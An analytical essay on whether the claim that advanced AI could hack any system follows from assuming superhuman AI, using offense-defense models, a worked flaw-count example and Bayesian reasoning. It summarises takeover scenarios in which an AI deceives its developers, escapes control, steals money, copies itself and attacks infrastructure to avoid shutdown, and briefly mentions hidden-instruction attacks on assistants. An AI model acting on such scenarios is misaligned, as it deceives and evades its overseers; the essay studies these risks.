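# Does the belief that advanced AI can hack anything follow from the belief in superhuman AI?

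## What is claimed about AI and hacking

Many people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI also expect such an AI to be able to break into any computer system it needs to. This second belief, the hack-anything claim, is usually one step in an account of how a program running in a data centre could overpower the people who built it. It sounds like a claim about computer security, a field with its own experts and a good deal of evidence, but people could also reach it by supposing that an AI would be far better than humans at nearly everything and applying that to hacking. The debate over the claim uses terms from both computer security and discussions of AI.

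### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and zero-days

Nearly all software contains mistakes. Bruce Schneier, in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), uses the word "vulnerability" only for a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose to create a condition they can then take advantage of. maraoz, in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, describes a vulnerability as a mismatch between what the programmer meant and what the program does. Such mismatches are common because people think loosely and computers follow instructions literally. An exploit is a technique, often a short program, for using a vulnerability. A patch is a correction that the software's maker releases, and it protects only the machines where someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026) mentions zero-days that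 had been in working code for ten to twenty years.

Schneier's example is the 2017 break-in at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Hackers from the Chinese military used a vulnerability in a software package called Apache Struts to get into a website where consumers could file complaints. From there they moved to other parts of the network and found usernames and passwords, which they used to reach still more of it. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people. On this account, the break-in depended on stolen passwords as well as a software flaw, so the claim that AI can hack anything covers more than finding bugs.

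### Superintelligence, takeoff and crux

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a superintelligence as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent human being. He limits this to tasks that can meaningfully be done "better" and where people are not already near the ceiling, the level beyond which more ability brings no better result. Go is a suitable test, unlike noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw. When the program AlphaGo Master beat everyone, Ke Jie, one of the strongest Go players in history, called it a "God of Go". A superintelligence would be that far ahead of people in most fields at once, though Nielsen notes that physics, economics and the limits of computation would still constrain it. His definition does not specify which other tasks have a ceiling, or how close the best people already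 are to it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming. It can do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer, and do it better than the most capable humans. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

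Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) divides expert opinion on superintelligence into six questions, one of which is whether takeoff will be hard (fast) or soft (slow). The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which an AI good at AI research helps build its successor. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this loop had already started at Anthropic, and that AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. The speed of takeoff matters for hacking because it determines how long people have to repair their systems before a far superhuman attacker exists.

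A crux is a claim that, if someone changed their mind about it, would also change their conclusion. Nielsen describes one without using the word. He thinks there is likely some cheap, undiscovered technology capable of ending humanity, while an acquaintance he respects enormously thinks this is extremely unlikely. Neither can prove their view, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different expertise and experience. He also says that anyone who is not a biologist, chemist, physicist or computer security researcher will find it hard to judge how seriously to take many of the catastrophe scenarios. If he is right, a person's knowledge of computer security should have some effect on their beliefs about AI.

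### How hacking enters the argument for catastrophe

The best-known source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide, summarises the book's sixth chapter, which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. On this list, hacking is a way to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control.

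In the takeover story that accompanies the list, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. At some point it becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and develops whatever superpowers it still lacked. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to, and finally acts openly.

The superpowers support only one premise of Bostrom's argument, that a superintelligence *could* take over. A university seminar's map of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets this premise beside two others about the AI's goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's abilities do not determine its final goals, so a very intelligent AI need not have kind ones. The instrumental convergence thesis is, roughly, that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, above all power. Hacking is part of the case for the first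 premise only.

Later writers also include hacking among the ways AI could gain power. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, presents Bostrom's list as the "standard" argument, including hacking into software across the world, then makes his own case based on the number of AIs. In one of his scenarios, AIs infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they can disable or control most other people's equipment. Amodei lists cyber operations among the ways his "country of geniuses" might dominate the world militarily. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has stolen billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an AI released with instructions to survive and spread might do the same on a larger scale. The AI could use the money to fund more ambitious projects, copy itself into scattered data centres, and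 break into cameras and private messages to find blackmail material. The document adds that an AI could hack robots to gain a foothold in the physical world.

That last step shows why the claim is so useful to the argument. An obvious objection to any story of AI takeover is that the AI has no body, which Amodei calls the best possible counterargument. Hacking answers this objection because so much of the world's money, machinery and communication already runs through computers. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or hacker could do from their computer. The claim that AI can hack anything would explain how an AI could use its thinking ability, which is harmless while the AI is contained, to get money, hardware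 and leverage over people.

Skill at hacking also undercuts one of the main precautions. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses making AI safer by controlling its options, for instance by keeping it on a computer without an internet connection. It compares this to not giving a contractor, Bob, access to the company bank account. This works because Bob can't get in on his own. If he were better at hacking, it might fail without his employer ever noticing.

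None of these stories strictly requires an AI that can break into *any* system. An AI that could empty many banks but not the most careful one would still be rich. The strong wording includes the qualifier "it needs to", and how much that weakens the claim depends on the AI's plan. Some plans also include alternatives to hacking. Karnofsky's AIs can recruit human allies, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) alongside hacking. Someone could therefore drop the claim that AI could hack anything and still think a takeover possible.

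### Two readings of the claim

The claim that advanced AI can hack anything can be read as an empirical belief about computer security. The belief is that software and networks have so many weak points, and their owners fix them so slowly, that a good enough attacker will always find a way in. A person could accept or reject this belief without having any opinion about superintelligence.

On the capability reading, the claim just applies the assumption of superhuman AI to one field. Someone who expects an AI to outdo everyone at chemistry, persuasion and strategy will also expect it to outdo everyone at hacking, without needing to know anything about software.

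Some claims in the literature about AI and hacking do not depend on AI being superhuman. Karnofsky, explaining how AIs might hide what they are doing on a company's servers, says that software seems to him to be full of security holes, many of which a fairly skilled person could find. He notes that this is not the topic of his piece, but his belief about security does not depend on anyone being superhuman. Carlsmith warns that a specialised system skilled at hacking into new computers and copying itself could spread widely. Such a system would not be a superintelligence, so his worry does not simply restate the assumption that one will exist.

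Bostrom's treatment fits the capability reading better. In *Superintelligence 8*, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. By definition, then, an AI with the hacking superpower is better at hacking than all the defenders on Earth combined are at stopping it. The AI gets this superpower through general self-improvement, and the explanation doesn't mention operating systems or passwords. The objections at this level are just as general and don't depend on knowledge of software. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He wrote that Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but that an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

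Which reading is right determines whether evidence about security could change anyone's mind about catastrophe. The online discussion *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* comes close to testing this. It opens with a computer scientist, whose doctorate is from outside AI, asking whether security work is worth doing. The author regards hacking as one of the main ways an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would gain power, but also maintains that unhackable systems are very possible, because a vulnerability exists only where somebody has put one. One example is seL4, an operating-system core whose designers used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The author then asks how much the risk from AI would fall if the world had brought the vulnerabilities in important software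 close to zero and replaced most of its old systems.

The answers differed. One commenter replied that a godlike superintelligence is "game over anyway", that nobody could realistically defend the world's computers against an AI as good at exploitation as the rest of humanity together, and that anything weaker is probably not lethal. For this commenter, assuming perfect security changes almost nothing. Another imagined an AI ahead of people in language and code but behind them in robotics, and concluded that impenetrable defences would neutralise its advantage. That person's estimate of the danger does depend on computer security, at least while AI abilities remain so uneven. Several others thought an AI would get around perfect software by manipulating people, though one of them still held that any hope of containing a hostile AGI requires vastly better security.

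A commenter with about 25 years of full-time security work argued instead from experience that skilled testers hired by an organisation to attack its own network almost always reach their objective, given reasonable time and no artificial limits. The commenter said that the AGI in this argument was "just weakly superhuman", and that greater speed alone would probably be enough for it to win. The argument combines a belief about security with a modest assumption of superhuman ability, which shows that one person can believe AI can hack anything on both grounds. Refuting one ground would then not refute the other.

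Someone who holds the claim purely on the security reading should raise or lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe in response to figures on how often attackers find zero-days, how quickly owners install patches, or how widely formal verification is used. These figures matter much less to someone who holds it on the capability reading. That person would change their estimate in response to evidence that AI will not get so far ahead of people, or will take a very long time to do so, and would treat a hacking test result mainly as one more measurement of how good AI has become.

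Optimists are divided in the same way. A person who trusts defenders to keep AI attackers out may know something about patching, verified software or the habits of network administrators. Or they may not expect AI to become much more capable than the people who defend computers now. Their confidence in the defences then comes from their view of AI, and a wave of successful break-ins would affect that confidence only as evidence of how capable AI had become.

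## Two different claims: attacking is easier, or the attacker is stronger

An AI might be able to hack anything for either of two reasons. One is offense-dominance, which means that breaking into computers is easier than protecting them, so an attacker usually beats an equally skilled and well-funded defender. The other is a capability gap, which means that the AI is so much more capable than the defenders that it would win even if defense were easier. Offense-dominance depends on what software and networks are like, whereas a capability gap depends only on who the two sides are.

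The claim that advanced AI can hack anything has a security reading, which rests mainly on offense-dominance (attacking is easier than defending), and a capability reading, which rests mainly on the AI being more capable than the defender. People often argue for one reading and conclude the other, because the AI gets in under both.

### Telling the two apart

A good chess engine beats every human player with either colour, so its wins show how much stronger it is but reveal almost nothing about whether White or Black has the easier task. Finding that out requires games between equally strong engines. From the normal starting position, those games mostly end in draws, with a small edge for White, who moves first. Chess is therefore close to balanced, even though a person has no chance against a good engine.

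The same swap works in principle for hacking. Suppose an AI breaks into a network that people defend. This could be because attacking is easier or because the AI is more capable. To find out which, we could have the AI defend the network while the people attack it. If the AI wins in both roles, its first win came from a capability gap. If it breaks in easily but cannot keep the people out, attacking is easier.

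The side with the more capable AI can still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting AI that may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. This would be offense-dominance even though the defender has the better model. The same paper argues that the offense-defense balance may matter most when a field approaches a performance ceiling, because then neither side has much of an advantage in performance. If that is right, the balance would matter more and more in a contest between two superhuman AIs, but rather little between a superhuman AI and a human security team.

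How much stronger the attacker must be depends on the balance between offence and defence. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines this balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If that ratio were 3:1, defence would have a large advantage, but an attacker with ten times the defender's strength would still win. So someone who believes advanced AI can hack anything because of a gap in strength doesn't have to believe that attacking is easy, only that the gap is larger than any advantage the defender has on every system the AI needs.

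Whether an attacker and a defender are equal depends on what is measured. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, list several ways to measure what each side puts in, including money spent and capability deployed. If both sides have the same budget, but the attacker spends it on a superhuman AI and wins against a defender who spends it on human staff, the result looks like offense-dominance because the sides are equal in money. Measured in ability, it is a capability gap. Two people could agree on every fact about this contest and still disagree about whether AI has made hacking "offense-dominant", so "equal" here means equal in both skill and resources.

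*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects more meanings of the term, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty or inconvenience of operating. It concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence whatever the verdict. That seems right for choosing a policy, but the verdict matters for explaining why people believe AI can hack anything, since one of the two possible grounds for that belief is that attackers have the easier job. Garfinkel and Dafoe advise speaking of *an* offense-defense balance, relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and persuading an employee to reveal a password may well have different balances.

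### Why the balance can reverse as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe reject an assumption behind ratios like 3:1, that if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. A country that builds a wall along half its border gains little protection, since attackers can concentrate on the open half. Doubling the spending closes the border and gives much more than twice the protection. They suggest the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of their cost, as a real example. They think the German invasion of 1940 would plausibly have been notably harder for Germany if both sides had had double the resources.

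They apply this idea to the search for zero-days. A system contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A looking for them, and the defenders, meaning everyone with an interest in patching the system, spend effort D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have missed it, so the expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

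The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defenders have missed. If a system has ten flaws and both sides always make equal efforts, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side puts in one unit of effort. The number peaks at 2.5 when each puts in five units, then falls to 0.9 at nine units and to zero at ten, when the defenders have found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

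When both sides put in little effort, they pick at random from a large set of flaws and rarely find the same one, so most of the attacker's discoveries are new to the defenders. When both put in a lot of effort, the defenders find nearly every flaw, and the attacker finds very few that they missed. A flaw that both sides find doesn't count as a zero-day, so overlap always helps the defence.

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions, for instance by allowing correlated discoveries and diminishing returns on effort, and the rise and fall still occurs. The assumption that the number of flaws is finite is harder to drop. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which restates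 their argument, says the defender eventually succeeds because a fixed system has only so many vulnerabilities, so enough investment can plausibly find them all.

In missile defence, where the defender cannot cover everything, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to favour the attacker at every scale. If an attacker fires twice as many missiles and a ship fires twice as many interceptors, each as likely to miss as before, then twice as many missiles get through. The ship probably cannot fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because they would interfere with one another. Anyone using their zero-day model to argue for optimism has to believe that software defenders, unlike the ship, can eventually cover nearly everything.

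The evidence available to Garfinkel and Dafoe in 2019 did not settle this. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defenders gain little by searching for flaws, and growth in effort on both sides strongly favours attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the most sophisticated study of how often flaws are rediscovered as supporting his claim, but not conclusively. Their model gives the same result as Rescorla's argument at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

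They also treat better automated tools for finding flaws as equivalent to extra effort by both sides, so their model predicts that improving the tools will help attackers up to a point and defenders beyond it. Different automated tools may also find the same flaws more often than different human experts do, which would favour the defender even early on. They call the short-term effect ambiguous, but think the long-run effect would seem to decisively favour defence if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

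So a person can be right that attacking is easier today but wrong to assume it will stay easier. Karnofsky mentions the impression that reasonably competent people can find plenty of security holes, but this concerns the low-effort part of the curve. It doesn't show what will happen when both sides have AIs that read code much better than any person. The model also doesn't support the optimistic assumption that AI will move the world to the far end of the curve.

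### A program with 100 flaws

A small example lets us vary the balance and the gap separately. It is essentially Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with probabilities in place of effort.

A program has 100 independent flaws. Before release, the defender finds and fixes each flaw with probability d. After release, the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability a. For a given flaw, the chance that the defender misses it and the attacker finds it is (1 − d)a. The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is therefore:

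1 − (1 − (1 − d)a)^100

| Defender finds each flaw (d) | Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 90 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 10 | above 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

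In the top five rows the two sides are equal. A defender who finds nine flaws in ten leaves about ten flaws unfound, and an equally good attacker finds about nine of those. Even an attacker who finds only one flaw in ten has a 63% chance of beating this defender, so attack is clearly dominant at this level of skill. When both sides find 99.99% of flaws, under the same rules, the attacker fails 99 times in 100. Whether software is offense-dominant therefore depends on how good the two sides are, even in a case this simple.

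The effect of a capability gap is clearest when both sides start out weak. If each side has a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 90% while the program and the defender stay the same, the attacker is almost certain to succeed.

When d = 0.9 and a = 0.9999, the attacker succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, but its extra skill adds very little, because an attacker no better than the defender would already succeed 99.99% of the time. The attacker succeeds because the defender has not improved. If the defender also found 99.99% of flaws, the attacker would have only a 1% chance.

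In the bottom row, even a perfect attacker, one who finds every flaw, has only a 1% chance against a defender at 0.9999, because there is usually no flaw left to find. More skill can't raise that chance, just as it can't improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses. For software like this, a capability gap supports the hack-anything claim only if the defender leaves flaws behind.

How skilled the defender must be depends on the size of the program. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, the attacker would again have a 63% chance if both sides were at 0.9999. The attacker's chances also depend on whether it has a particular target in mind. Suppose there are 1,000 separate programs like the original one, all with defenders at 0.9999. An equally skilled attacker has a 1% chance against any given program but a better than 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. The claim that advanced AI can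 hack anything covers both an AI that wants money and can choose among many victims, and an AI that needs the weapons controls of one careful government.

The example leaves out new code, which brings new flaws, so the defender's task is never finished. It also treats a flaw as gone once the defender finds it, but the flaw still has to be fixed, and fixes take time to reach every machine. Finally, it leaves out people. If an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, the number of flaws in the program doesn't matter. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks to future work.

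The example also treats all flaws as equally hard to find, but in real software some are obvious and some very subtle. When the attacker and defender are equally able, the attacker mostly misses the same subtle flaws as the defender, so it does worse than in the table. A far abler attacker doesn't have this disadvantage, because it would find the subtle flaws that people cannot see. A defender might remove even those with formal verification.

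### Models in which both sides keep improving

Three formal models from 2026 add some of what the example leaves out, and they disagree about whether equal improvement helps attackers or defenders.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software that keeps acquiring new flaws. Each flaw waits until the defender discovers it, then joins a queue for patching. Attackers who know about a flaw draw in others, so the number working on it can grow like a population. The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The effective patching rate is patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. Because both conditions must hold, very fast patching cannot compensate for slow discovery.

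In the paper's numerical example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, the defender discovers flaws at 0.25 and effective patching runs at 0.20. Attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. When AI capability doubles on both sides, effective patching jumps to 1.20 and discovery rises to 0.50, but attacker growth reaches 0.55, slightly faster than discovery, and the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded. According to the paper, this does not mean attackers exploit every flaw infinitely often. A few flaws that stay open for an unusually long time attract so much activity that the average has no limit.

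The defence collapsed when both sides improved by the same factor, but how strongly this supports offense-dominance depends on which rates double. Attacker growth in the model is the rate at which attackers draw in others minus the rate at which they exploit the flaw and leave. To isolate the effect of scaling, the paper doubles the first rate, from 0.40 to 0.80, and holds the second at 0.25, so growth more than triples. If AI also doubled the second rate, the paper's formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. If every rate in the model doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, the result would be 34 exploits again, because the same contest would run twice as fast.

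The unbounded average also depends on attackers attracting more attackers indefinitely. In another version of the model, where their interest fades with time, the average cannot grow without limit. The model does show convincingly that a defender can lose ground by improving unevenly. For example, an AI that writes patches quickly is little help if nobody has found the flaws.

Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models the attacker's AI as making attacks more potent and the defender's AI less effective. For example, if the defender is good at detecting intrusions, the attacker invests in evading detection, and if the defender is good at sorting alerts, the attacker floods the system with them. Bono compares the two sides using a ratio, R, which divides the increase in the chance of a breach from a little more investment in attack by the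 decrease from a little more investment in defence. A value below 1 favours the defender.

R rises as the defender invests more, because the attacker then has more defence to undermine. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore shrink it by spending more. Garfinkel and Dafoe found nearly the opposite because they model defence differently. Their defender works through a finite list of flaws and eventually reaches the end, while Bono's runs detection and response indefinitely against an opponent who studies it. Real security work includes both, so whether joint improvement favours attack or defence may depend on how much of defence is fixing flaws and how much is catching intruders. R also measures only the effect of the next unit of investment on each side, and Bono warns that the eventual outcome depends on costs and on how the two sides respond to each other.

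Bono's main result concerns organisations with many places to attack. Suppose an organisation has a fixed capacity to process warnings, divided among all these places. If a warning from one place never helps to detect an attack on another, R at the start of the contest grows in proportion to the number of places, so an organisation with 100 of them has an R 100 times as high as it would with one. If every warning helps everywhere, the number of places has no effect on R. By Bono's formula, even a tenth of full sharing reduces the factor of 100 to about nine. These results cover a single defender. Bono also argues on economic grounds that separate organisations would share too little information with each other and spend too much on their own protection, but says the model does not formally derive this. Sharing warnings also can't prevent a break-in through a compromised supplier, and helps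 only once the attacker starts to exploit the access.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how to defend AI systems against attacks such as a document with hidden instructions that divert an AI assistant from its task. Their results apply to ordinary software only by analogy, but the structure is similar, with testers discovering attacks, developers repairing the system, and attackers searching for whatever remains.

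They prove that the defender eventually covers every attack if the set of possible attacks is finite, each remaining attack always has some minimum chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 100 possible attacks and at least a one-in-ten chance of finding each remaining one in every round of testing, their bound guarantees a 99% chance of complete protection after 93 rounds. If the set keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer and longer conversations, the defender can eventually cover each particular attack and still have some attack uncovered at every moment, which is enough for a persistent attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that no new flaws appear corresponds to the finite case, and the contrast suggests that any optimistic conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

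The second half of the paper presents a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender chooses how quickly to discover weaknesses and how quickly to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend searching, and gives up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold is higher when a successful break-in is worth more to the attacker or searching is more productive, and lower when searching costs more.

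With the paper's illustrative starting values, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the attacker's search productivity and the defender's discovery and repair rates all double, the success rate falls to about 29%, so equal improvement helps the defender. If everything except the repair rate doubles, the success rate stays at 50%. If only the attacker's productivity rises, by a factor of a hundred, the success rate reaches 95%. That increase comes entirely from a capability gap, in a model where improvement on both sides can favour defence. The defender also has to do more to make an attacker give up if it badly wants one particular system, as an AI trying to escape its developers might.

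An attacker with unlimited productivity would win almost every time in this model, where both sides race to find the same weakness. But a perfect attacker has only a 1% chance against the best defender of the 100-flaw program, where the defender finishes searching before the attacker begins. How much a capability gap helps the attacker therefore depends partly on whether defenders can use good tools on their systems before a much stronger attacker starts looking.

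## What it means for one belief to be derived from another

Let S stand for "AI becomes broadly superhuman" and H for "advanced AI can hack anything." If someone believes H because they expect AI to be far more capable than the defenders, it is natural to say that they derived H from S. This could mean that S logically implies H, that S makes H much more probable, or that the person came to believe H by way of S. A belief can be derived in one of these senses without being derived in the others, and the sense affects which evidence should change the person's mind.

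### Logical entailment

One belief entails another if there is no possible situation in which the first is true and the second is false. On Nielsen's definition of superintelligence, the belief in superhuman AI does not entail the belief that advanced AI can hack anything. An AI could meet that definition and still fail to break into a few systems, either because hacking was one of the exceptions the definition allows or because those systems had no flaws to find.

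If S is defined more strongly, to include Bostrom's hacking superpower, H almost follows from the meaning of the words, but S becomes harder to believe. Somebody who is 90% sure that AI will outdo people at nearly everything may be only 70% sure that it will out-hack all of civilisation. The stronger definition only moves their doubt from the link between S and H to S itself.

If S entails H, then discovering that H is false would also prove that S is false. In the same way, if every egg in a box is fresh, then any one of them is fresh, so a single rotten egg proves that they aren't all fresh. Anyone who thinks H follows from S must therefore accept that a system no AI could ever break into, even when it needed to, would be evidence against S.

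### Probabilistic dependence

Most people who derive H from S probably have something looser in mind, namely that H is nearly certain if S is true and much less likely if S is false. Imagine that Ana gives S a probability of 0.9. She thinks the probability of H is 0.95 if S is true, written P(H|S), and 0.3 if S is false. Her overall probability for H is:

P(H) = (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.885

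The 0.3 covers several possibilities. Software might have so many holes that attackers no better than today's experts can get in everywhere. Or AI might become superhuman at hacking without becoming superhuman at much else. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes a "blitz" by an AI that is superhuman in areas such as hacking or speed and at least roughly human at long-term planning, but not broadly superintelligent. It might attack power, finance and communications networks despite poor odds because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise.

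A second person, Ben, has spent his career in network security. He also gives S a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.95 if S is true. But he thinks software is so badly defended that he gives H a probability of 0.9 even if S is false, which makes his overall probability for H 0.945. Ana and Ben both expect AI to be able to hack anything, and their probabilities are close. But if both lowered their probability for S to 0.5, Ana's probability for H would drop to about 0.63, while Ben's would drop only to about 0.93.

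Ana's belief is derived in the probabilistic sense and Ben's is not, although they assign the same value to P(H|S). A high P(H|S) is therefore not enough to show that someone derives H from S. The difference between P(H|S) and P(H|not S) also matters. For Ana that difference is 0.65, so if she lowers her probability of S by 10 percentage points, her probability of H falls by 6.5 points.

### How security evidence affects a derived belief

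Suppose Ana finds evidence favouring defenders that is four times as likely to turn up if H is false as if H is true. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, she should divide the odds on H by four wherever the evidence applies. Assume for now that the evidence has no bearing on S, so P(S) stays at 0.9.

The effect of the evidence depends on whether it still matters when S is true. If it matters only when S is false, the odds on H in that case go from 3:7 to 3:28, a probability of just under 0.1. Ana thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that S is false, so her overall probability for H falls from 0.885 to about 0.86. If the evidence matters equally when S is true, the odds on H in that case go from 19:1 to 19:4, a probability of about 0.83, and her overall probability falls to about 0.75. Lowering P(S) to 0.5 had a larger effect than either, bringing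 the probability of H to about 0.63 without any security evidence.

One piece of evidence makes the two cases look fairly similar. They separate quickly if Ana finds more evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the others:

| Pieces of evidence favouring defenders | P(H) if the evidence bears only on worlds without S | P(H) if it bears equally on worlds with S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
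| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

In the middle column, no amount of evidence can push H below 0.855, the part of Ana's probability that comes from worlds where S is true. In the right-hand column, three pieces of evidence are enough to make her think H is probably false, although she is still 90% sure that AI will become broadly superhuman. So H is protected in the middle column because the evidence makes no difference if S is true, not because Ana is confident in H.

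The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation "screening off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) introduces his ideas with two geysers about a mile apart, which erupt at irregular intervals but usually at almost the same time. The natural guess is that they share a source. If they do, watching one geyser helps predict the other, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows what the source is doing. In that case, the source screens off each geyser from the other.

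In the middle column, S screens off the security evidence from H. Someone who doesn't know whether S is true learns a little about H from the evidence, but someone who supposes that S is true gives H a probability of 0.95 before and after reading it. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as conditional independence, meaning that two otherwise correlated things become independent given a third. In Reichenbach's account of common causes, both the presence and the absence of the cause screen off its effects from each other. In Ana's case, only the truth of S screens off the evidence, which matters a great deal if S is false.

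Whether S screens off security evidence depends on what the evidence is about. Suppose a survey finds that companies now install patches in five days instead of ten. If an AI can find new flaws in minutes, faster patching may hardly change its chances, so S could screen off most of what the survey shows. Formal verification is different, because a proof about a program holds no matter who attacks it. Ana could reply that the AI would get around the program, perhaps by deceiving an employee, but she would have to defend that further claim about how systems fail. The assumption that AI will be superhuman doesn't by itself make all security evidence irrelevant.

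### Security evidence can also change S

So far we have held P(S) fixed, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is often unrealistic. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if H is false as if H is true, whether or not S is true. Ana thinks H is false in only 5% of the worlds with S but in 70% of the worlds without it. The evidence is therefore more likely in a world without S, so it should lower her confidence in S as well as in H.

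Suppose the evidence has a relative likelihood of 1 if H is true and 4 if H is false. Its average likelihood is then (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 4) = 1.15 in worlds with S and (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 4) = 3.1 in worlds without S. Bayes' theorem lowers P(S) from 0.9 to about 0.77 and P(H) to about 0.66, rather than 0.75. The closer the link between S and H, the more strongly evidence against H should count against S. Ana could avoid lowering P(S) only by showing that the evidence is about equally likely whether or not AI becomes broadly superhuman. That may be true of a survey about patching, but it is harder to argue if the evidence is that very capable AI systems keep failing to break into well-defended networks.

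A hacking test measures an AI's ability as well as the strength of its targets, so its results can also be evidence about S. If AI systems improve at hacking much faster than Ana expected, she may conclude that they will soon become superhuman at other things too. Raising P(S) from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise her P(H) from about 0.63 to about 0.76, even if she learned nothing about how secure software is. The cyber results of 2025 and 2026 could therefore matter even to someone whose belief in H is entirely derived, though mainly as evidence about AI.

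### What a derived belief adds to a forecast of catastrophe

If one neighbour says that a bridge is closed, and a second says the same but only heard it from the first, there is still just one report. Treating a derived belief as a separate reason to expect catastrophe is the same mistake as counting the neighbours' statements as two reports.

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 if S and H are both true, and 0.3 if S is true but H is false. Since she gives H a probability of 0.95 if S is true, her chance of catastrophe given S is (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.3) = 0.49. If she became certain of H, this would rise only to 0.5. Once she has assumed superhuman AI, adding that it could hack anything should barely change her forecast, because she already thought that was very likely.

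H can add almost no support to a forecast of catastrophe and still be an important step in the argument for it. If Ana became certain that H was false, and remained certain of S, her chance of catastrophe would fall from 0.49 to 0.3. Evidence that H is false would change her forecast much more than evidence that it is true, because she already expects it to be true.

Critics of catastrophe arguments can make the opposite mistake by estimating the probability of each step in an AI takeover separately and multiplying the results. With Ana's figures, multiplying 0.9 for S by 0.885 for H gives about 0.80. But the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, because H is more likely when S is true. With several closely related steps, the error could become large.

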